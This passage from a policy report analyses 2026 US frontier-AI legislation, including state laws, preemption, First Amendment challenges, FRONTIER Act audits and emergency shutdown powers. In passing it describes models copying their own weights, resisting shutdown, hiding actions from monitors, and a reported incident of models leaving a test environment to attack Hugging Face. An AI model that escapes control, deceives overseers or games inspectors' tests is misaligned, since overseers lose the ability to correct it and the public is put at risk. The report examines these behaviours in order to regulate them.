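By that rule, members introduced at least four bills between July and September 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them: the Secure AI Development Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. The fourth is the September bill from Senators Schatz and Warner for an AI Safety Board. None is known to have left committee by early December. The total since 2023 is almost certainly higher than four, but none of those bills has become law.

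Bills that require less of developers have done better. A House committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. The bill falls outside the strict rule because it is mainly about coordination between government and industry.

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from June, has 23 entries under "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers". Most are about chatbots, prices or China, and only one, a package on children's safety, had passed either chamber. The only enacted law on the whole list, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with sexual images published without consent.

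Most bills fail, whatever their subject. *Legislation of the 119th Congress*, a page on the unofficial site Congress.wiki, counted 14,757 bills introduced over 16 months and 83 signed, or about 0.6%. If each frontier AI bill independently had the same chance, there would be a 57% probability that none of a hundred such bills became law. Congress also passes many measures inside larger bills. In July, for example, the House included an AI incident reporting program for the Pentagon in its version of the annual defense bill, which passed 216 to 212. The lack of a federal law is therefore only weak evidence that Congress is unusually hostile to controls on AI.

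### Which explanations fit?

The evidence for lobbying as a cause is strongest for the RAISE Act, because there is direct reporting that it influenced the governor. The evidence for SB 1047 is circumstantial. Companies opposed the bill, and the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing it don't fully explain his choice. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* reports that Meta spent $6.5 million and Google $3.35 million to influence federal policy. Totals like these usually cover everything a company lobbies about, so they are weak evidence about any one bill.

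Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, while Hochul was deciding what to do about the RAISE Act. It soon targeted Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, in his campaign for Congress. The committee can't explain the 2024 veto, which happened before it existed. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

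Industry is also more divided than the lobbying explanation suggests. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois law, including its audits. A company's staff can also want stronger rules than its lobbyists do. In July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary.

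Fear of losing to China explains federal decisions better than state ones. Trump withdrew his stricter order in May 2026 because of that fear, but Newsom's veto message doesn't mention China, and Hochul's stated complaint was about clarity.

Legislators may fairly hesitate over a ban on unreasonable risks, since experts disagree about how to measure them. But uncertain evidence is a poor reason to drop whistleblower protections or cut fines by 90%, because legislators can protect whistleblowers and set large fines without predicting what the next model will be able to do.

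There is little evidence so far that rivalry between committees stalls proposals. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists no action after that, but the bill was only introduced on 23 July. Committee rivalry also can't explain what happened to the California and New York bills, which had already passed their legislatures.

Proposals stall or shrink because several people can block a bill or demand changes to it. Governor Newsom of California had to accept or reject SB 1047 whole, and he vetoed it, while Governor Hochul of New York was able to negotiate a narrower RAISE Act. In Congress, a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's approval. The power to block a bill matters only when someone wants to use it. Governor Pritzker of Illinois could have vetoed SB 315, the strongest of the three state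 laws, but he signed it.

The Hugging Face break-in had not led to a federal law four months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for it on 21 July 2026, although many people had expected a serious incident to break the deadlock. It may have helped to produce bills, since members of Congress introduced the Secure AI Development Act on the day of OpenAI's admission and the other two July bills two days later. States don't always need an incident to pass a law, as Pritzker signed the Illinois law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A disaster with many deaths might have a stronger effect on Congress.

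The best explanation for why state proposals stalled or shrank is that governors wanted lighter rules and had the power to get them. Industry pressure was clearest in New York. The stalled federal proposals need less explanation because bills usually fail in Congress.

### Did the cuts improve the laws?

Supporters of the narrower laws can make a good case. "Unreasonable risk" has no agreed measure for AI, so a developer might not have known whether it had broken SB 1047 until a court ruled. A developer writing a plan before training must also guess what the model will be able to do. SB 53 requires information that developers can supply now. It also requires regular summaries on internal use, which SB 1047 did not.

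Delay can also keep a law from depending on arrangements that soon change. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The federal government has since renamed the institute twice, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how its mission has changed. Had SB 1047 become law, it might have needed amending within two years.

These arguments justify only some of the cuts. A 72-hour deadline is as clear as a 15-day one, and an audit doesn't require a court to decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would have required protocols clear enough for an outsider to check, which might have prevented the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its audits would have started two years before those in Illinois.

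The narrower laws were meant to gather evidence before stricter rules, but they left out some of the best ways to gather it. California could have dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risks while keeping its audits and broader definition of an incident. The resulting law would have been more cautious than SB 1047 and would have produced much more evidence than SB 53.

### After the November 2026 elections

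Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. By WilmerHale's count in mid-November, they had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. On those numbers, they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need about five Republican senators to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate if every member voted.

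Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. At least some will have support from both parties. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act has one sponsor from each party.

The election gave Democrats more power but not a clear mandate on catastrophic risk. WilmerHale says candidates from both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has asked the new Congress for AI safety standards but also hopes for more attention to consumer protection and access to the technology (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Legislators could easily spend their limited time on those subjects instead of on catastrophic risk.

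A proposed Senate select committee could bring scattered AI hearings together. But select committees usually investigate rather than write legislation, so the standing committees might still have to approve any bill.

President Trump is the larger obstacle, since he has said that AI companies should police themselves. But in July his administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite. Trump might sign a bill with modest federal duties if it also limited state laws, which he has long wanted to do.

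Newsom's second and last term as governor of California ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any later bill that brings back the clauses Newsom rejected.

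## Can Washington or the courts override the state laws?

Congress can override the state laws on frontier developers by passing a statute, and courts can strike them down if they violate the Constitution. Neither had done so by early December 2026. President Trump can't cancel a state law himself, but he has ordered officials to sue states and to withhold money from them.

### What an executive order can do

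Under the Constitution, a valid act of Congress overrides conflicting state law. An agency's regulation can too, but only on subjects where Congress has given the agency power. An executive order can't override state law, so developers must follow SB 53 whatever an order says about it.

The first attempt at federal preemption came in May 2025, when a House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI. More than 30 California legislators from both parties objected that it threatened public safety and state sovereignty, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

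Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave these instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department announced it on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.
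- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce must deny states on that list part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
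- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers must draft a federal law that preempts state AI laws but spares those on subjects such as child safety.

Federal funding is probably the strongest of these tools. An agency could offer a state a grant in return for a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts, which would suspend the law without repealing it. But agencies can attach only some kinds of conditions to money that Congress has already assigned.

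The other routes look weaker. The FCC would have to show that its powers over communications extend to AI models, and the FTC's statement would have little effect on SB 53, which doesn't dictate what models output.

### The Great American AI Act

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting federal rules in their place. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would do both. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner, and Trahan was motivated partly by Mythos's hacking abilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

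The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and $500 million revenue test as the states. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system on an authorized budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

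The audits would go further than those in Illinois. A large developer would need an audit by an organisation licensed by the center within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its framework.

The draft defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. An optimistic auditor could therefore approve very dangerous models.

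In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means everything a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their laws on how people use AI and their general laws that apply to every business. Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It could probably have gone ahead, because it relies on general laws.

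Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. It is also unclear how much of each law would survive. The preemption section defines "deploy" as making a model available for use and doesn't require the user to be outside the company. A state could therefore argue that its rules on internal use still applied, because the developer had deployed the model to its own engineers.

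The timing favours developers. The freeze would start on enactment, while the first audit could come a year later. The freeze and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a developer might go through only about five audits.

### Who rejected the bargain

Three Democrats who co-chair the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026) rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Americans for Responsible Innovation had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state against preemption. Its president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but didn't think it offered enough to justify preemption.

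State lawmakers objected too. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned that the freeze would limit their ability to respond while the technology was changing quickly. They stressed harm to children, workers and artists. That argument is less convincing because the draft spares most laws on how companies offer or use AI, but it has some basis. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a state law on chatbots could be at risk if it required changes to how a model is trained.

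The draft also had critics who wanted less regulation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The sponsors called the draft a starting point for discussion, and the later FRONTIER Act has been revised into a federal floor.

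Carson's objection is the most serious, because nobody can predict what states will need to respond to over three years. For example, GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model three years before the draft appeared.

### A ceiling and a floor

Incident deadlines show how a federal ceiling differs from a federal floor. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's law and the federal draft give them 15 days. Suppose a developer loses control of an unreleased model at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, and someone is injured but there is no further danger to life.

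| Federal law | Report due in New York | Report due in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| None | Thursday 10 June, 9 a.m. | None |
| 15-day floor | Thursday 10 June, 9 a.m. | Tuesday 22 June |
| 15-day ceiling | None | Tuesday 22 June |

Under a federal ceiling, New York officials would wait up to 12 more days for the report, and they would get it only if federal law gave them access.

But a federal ceiling can be an improvement if it covers more than the state laws. The draft's list of incidents includes stolen weights, failed safeguards and loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which California decided was not reportable. The draft is narrower in one respect, since it has no separate category for deception of the developer. A federal floor with the same list would have required these reports in every state and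 let New York keep its shorter deadline.

### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 is publicly known. The largest developers have little reason to sue. Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, and OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53.

The Justice Department intervened against a state AI law for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's law was meant to prevent AI from discriminating in sensitive decisions. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

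Three days later a judge suspended enforcement of the law until the court could rule on xAI's request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado had joined the request for a pause because its legislators might replace the law. The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53, which does not concern race or sex.

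### Can a state make a developer speak?

A more relevant case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing among other things that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech.

Courts apply three main standards to laws like this. They are most lenient when a state requires disclosure of plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. They demand a stronger justification for regulating other commercial speech, and they usually strike down laws that force people to express opinions.

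On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he concluded that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because the summaries it requires help customers choose between models. He decided only that the law could stay in effect during the case, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. Lawfare reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim.

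The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws. Such a ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but they would probably consider it.

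SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because it requires developers to give judgements as well as facts. The Ninth Circuit ruled against two similar California requirements in 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make online companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about reports on how social media companies define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 also makes it give opinions, about catastrophic risk. Keeping a report confidential might not solve the problem, since the reports in *NetChoice* were meant for officials rather than the public.

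A good reply for California is that those two laws put pressure on companies over lawful speech that their users could see, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the state in the AB 2013 case. In a brief described in its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argues that governments should have wide freedom to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

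The basic facts required in a release report are probably the part of SB 53 safest from a free-speech challenge, and the discussion of risks required in a framework is the most exposed. The duty to follow a framework regulates conduct rather than speech, but it would have little effect if a court struck down the duty to write one. The Institute for Law & AI says this makes careful drafting important. A state could reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and descriptions of safeguards instead of general views about danger.

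### Can one state regulate a national product?

Trump's order also accuses states of regulating beyond their borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long held that this power limits what states can do even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A developer can't realistically train a separate model for each state, so a California rule on training affects customers everywhere.

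The closest Supreme Court case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which lived outside California. The court rejected the challenge, and all nine justices agreed that a state law isn't automatically invalid because it affects business in other states.

A challenger can still win by showing that a law discriminates against companies from other states, or that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The discrimination argument would almost certainly fail against SB 53, because the law applies equally to the many large developers based in California. The burden argument is weak because much of the burden is paperwork that developers were already producing. The burden argument would be stronger against a state that banned some kinds of training, or if several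 states required incompatible safeguards.

### One rule or several?

The policy case for preemption is better than the constitutional one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan's argument that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A national regulator could also use classified information and hire specialists that a state office can't afford. And it seems odd for legislators in Sacramento to set rules for a model used in Texas, where nobody can vote them out.

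The argument about the cost of differing rules is weaker for frontier developers. Trump's order expresses concern about start-ups, but few of them train models above 10^26 FLOP, and one framework can satisfy most of the three state laws. The argument is stronger against AB 2013, which has no size threshold and so also applies to small companies. It would also become stronger against frontier laws if another ten states passed versions with different definitions.

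Supporters of state action reply that Congress has had years to write a national rule and hasn't done it. Representative Doris Matsui of California used the phrase "laboratories of democracy" in a letter opposing the planned order (Matsui, 2025). The Great American AI Act is good evidence for this view, because Obernolte and Trahan took most of its frontier rules from California, New York and Illinois, and Congress would have had much less to copy if the 2025 moratorium had passed. Virginia legislators had also considered licensing independent auditors before the draft appeared, and enacted a law to study the idea.

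Having several state enforcers also protects against a federal government that doesn't want to act. The draft partly keeps this protection by letting state attorneys general receive the audit reports and sue. But if the US attorney general sued first, states could not bring their own cases over the same violation until the federal case ended. An administration friendly to a company could use this to delay a tougher state case.

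Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free enterprise, thinks preemption will need a bipartisan compromise, and the 99 to 1 vote suggests that few senators will give up state laws without getting something in return. Congress could make preemption more acceptable to them by preempting each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. Developers would still get a single national rule, and either a state or a federal auditor would be checking their work every year.

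## Could the law require audits, corrections, shutdowns or compensation?

Congress could let developers train and release models without prior approval and still require audits, order corrections, shut down a dangerous model, or make the developer pay for the harm it causes. Members of Congress have drafted bills for all four, but none had become law by early December 2026. Audits, corrections and shutdowns depend on someone noticing a problem in time. Compensation works by making developers expect to pay for harm, so it depends on whether they could pay.

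Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the most detailed of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026 as the successor to their Great American AI Act.

### Audits on a fixed schedule

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers of models above 10^26 FLOP into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

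| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report incidents within 72 hours; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

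Unlike the states' $500 million revenue test, the spending test would cover a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells little. A laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside both upper tiers, however much it spent.

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The verifier decides whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, using the cost-benefit test from the June draft, and must consider models the company uses only internally.

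The calendar triggers a verifier's report, so nobody has to suspect a problem first. The process then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommendation.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
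4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends Commerce the outcome and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The developer must give the verifier access to its records, staff and systems, though it can impose narrow security rules. The developer can respond to a finding but can't appeal it.

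Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the day the first available verifier got its licence. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August, and the first compulsory verification might not begin until the autumn of 2028.

Supporters like the flexibility. Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes, whereas a statute would fix one method in place. King makes a similar case in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but praised the new bill's "strong auditing provisions" in reactions published by Capitol Releases. Industry was less keen. A critic quoted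 by the Washington Examiner had already complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June version.

The bill's most damaging omission is whistleblower protection, which the June draft included. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* both object to this. The forum post notes that the bill's incident portal accepts reports from any member of the public, so an employee could report a danger to Commerce, but the bill wouldn't protect their job afterward. Auditors need employees to come forward because a company that wants to hide something will leave it out of the files it hands over.

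### Who picks the auditor?

Under the July text, a very large developer chooses its own verifier and pays the fee. The verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. Commerce can revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But the developer could still drop a verifier that reports serious faults.

Financial auditing has worked in much the same way for decades, with mixed results. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect them, but companies still pay their own auditors. In 46% of the audits the board inspected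 in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate across the profession is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

Some evidence is more favorable to auditors. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed companies and found no significant link between auditors' consulting fees and their willingness to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and a ruined reputation more than they valued the fees.

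The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Even then, a verifier that had followed the department's rules would not be liable. Some protection is reasonable, since a small firm might refuse work that could expose it to a trillion-dollar claim, but a cap on damages would have solved that problem while keeping the verifier liable for some of the harm.

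The best experiment on changing who picks the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, covering 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. For about half the plants, the trial assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. The trial made these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

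Trahan's revisions of 19 November 2026 would have the government assign evaluators, which addresses the central problem. The Gujarat results suggest adding repeat checks and a fee that the developer can't negotiate. The July text already allows repeat checks, because Commerce can order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings.

Assigning verifiers to developers, instead of letting developers choose them, matters more in AI than in accounting because there are so few clients. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients and still gave in to pressure from Enron. If six developers qualify as very large, a verifier that upsets one of them risks losing a sixth of its market.

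*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing examiners inside the companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would see decisions as the company makes them instead of six months later. They could also come to adopt the company's point of view, so a regulator would need to rotate them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups made the less specific demand that audits be mandatory and independent.

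### From advice to orders

Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's monitoring software misses most of a model's attempts to copy its own weights. The verifier recommends cutting the model's internet access until the developer fixes the software. The developer says it will look into the problem next quarter, and the verifier gives its opinion that this isn't good enough.

Under the July text, a developer that allows access and replies to a recommendation may not have to carry it out. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to reply, but doesn't expressly penalise failing to carry out a recommendation. Commerce must write rules on when corrections become mandatory, yet the penalty clause doesn't mention those rules. Officials could force corrections indirectly by raising the minimum standards for frameworks, because a court can order a developer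 to follow its framework, but this would take months. The only fast power is an emergency order, which is meant for imminent catastrophes.

The November revisions would fill this gap with enforceable orders. They would also guarantee evaluators' access, create an Office of AI Security and require developers to report near misses, which would help officials decide when an order is necessary. Like the June draft, the July bill already covers stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. A near-miss rule could add cases in which a safeguard failed but luck or a second safeguard prevented damage. One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had also pushed in August for language on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

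A developer could normally challenge a correction order in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress set up a different review process. Judges would ask whether the agency had good reasons and followed the proper steps, and would probably defer to the agency on technical questions.

Correction orders will work best when the remedy is easy to describe and check. For example, an inspector can confirm that a company has disconnected a test network from the internet. An order to make a model stop deceiving its developer would be harder to carry out and check, because nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, and a model might learn to pass the inspector's tests while still deceiving its developer elsewhere. In such cases, officials may only be able to restrict how the company uses the model.

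### Emergency stops

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to switch their models off and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The FRONTIER Act gives a competing power to the Commerce Department. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the AI Kill Switch Act because no existing law required developers to keep the ability to switch their models off, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

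| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened: loss of control, resistance to shutdown, concealment from monitors, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of commerce |
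| What the developer must do | Take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown; preserve the weights and activity records; warn users | Suspend or restrict training, release or internal use |
| Time limit | None stated | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| First appeal | To the department within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days | Hearing request within 10 days, with a decision due in 30 |
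| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, plus up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The Kill Switch Act would let the department act only after an incident, which is an awkward condition. An incident could be as minor as a model hiding one trivial action from a monitor, although the department's response would have to be proportionate. But officials could not act before an incident, even with strong evidence that a model was about to help terrorists make a weapon.

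The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began as a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply. The better reading is that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment and attacked a real company, but a developer shouldn't be able to argue otherwise in an emergency. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why it fits the case so poorly.

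The bill may also fail to cover unreleased models. It applies to a company that offers a system to others through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a new model would be exempt until it had a year of sales, and a model for internal use would be exempt indefinitely. Officials could correct this by rule, because the bill tells the department to update its definitions within 90 days.

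The FRONTIER Act avoids these problems because it allows action before any harm and covers training and internal use. Its weakness is that no court could review a provisional order before Commerce issued a final one, unless the developer challenged the power itself as unconstitutional. If Commerce served a provisional order on 1 June 2027, the developer could ask for a hearing at once and get a decision by 1 July, but the order could run until 8 July. If the developer waited the full 10 days before asking, the order could last until 16 July. A court might never review an order as short as the 18-day one against Anthropic.

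In return, the developer would get written reasons, access to the evidence, and a list of conditions for lifting the order, none of which Anthropic got. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes the new power as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This probably wouldn't bar another order like the one in June, because the commerce secretary's stated ground then was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could give the same reason.

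The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This authority is narrower than the Kill Switch Act's because it would not cover concealment that put nobody at risk. It could also be used sooner, since a danger can be immediate before anyone has suffered harm. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the legislative text, and much will depend on how it defines "immediate".

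Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for company risk officers, criticises emergency shutdown proposals for assuming that someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe and that the shutdown will work. Requiring drills would be an easy way to address the second problem. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to maintain the technical ability to stop a model but doesn't expressly require drills. A hospital or bank that relies on the model would also need a rehearsed way to switch to something else, or officials may hesitate to order a shutdown.

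Without good incident reports, a shutdown power will mostly be useful after the damage is done. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, so an official relying on OpenAI would have learned of it too late.

### When the weights have escaped

A shutdown works well when the developer holds the only copy of the weights, because the company can stop its own servers and cut off every customer within minutes. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that such closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

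If thieves have copied the weights, or the model has copied itself to someone else's computers, shutting down the original does not stop the copy. A shutdown order could still prevent the original from helping the copy, and the duty to preserve weights and activity records would help investigators work out what had escaped and how to defend against it.

Published weights are a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its output. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could therefore keep running and modifying them. The Kill Switch Act covers hosted services and similar mechanisms, so it seems to leave out a company that only publishes weights.

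Officials could still slow the spread of a published open model by getting websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. The size of frontier models helps a little. At one byte per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, more than the memory of 12 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that many chips, so most users would need a hosting company that the government could find. But a foreign government or a criminal group with modest funds could buy its own chips. The last good time to intervene is therefore before publication, and an emergency power helps only if officials know of the danger by then.

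### Making developers pay

Liability can be enforced without inspectors. After harm occurs, the victim sues, a judge or jury decides the case, and a developer that loses pays compensation or appeals. The prospect of such lawsuits is meant to make developers more careful.

Under negligence, the ordinary rule in American law, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That is difficult when even experts can't say which change in training would have prevented the accident. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and apply a version of it to defective products. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet, because it must pay for the harm it causes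 even if it was careful.

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

expected harm = 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

expected payment = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million at most.

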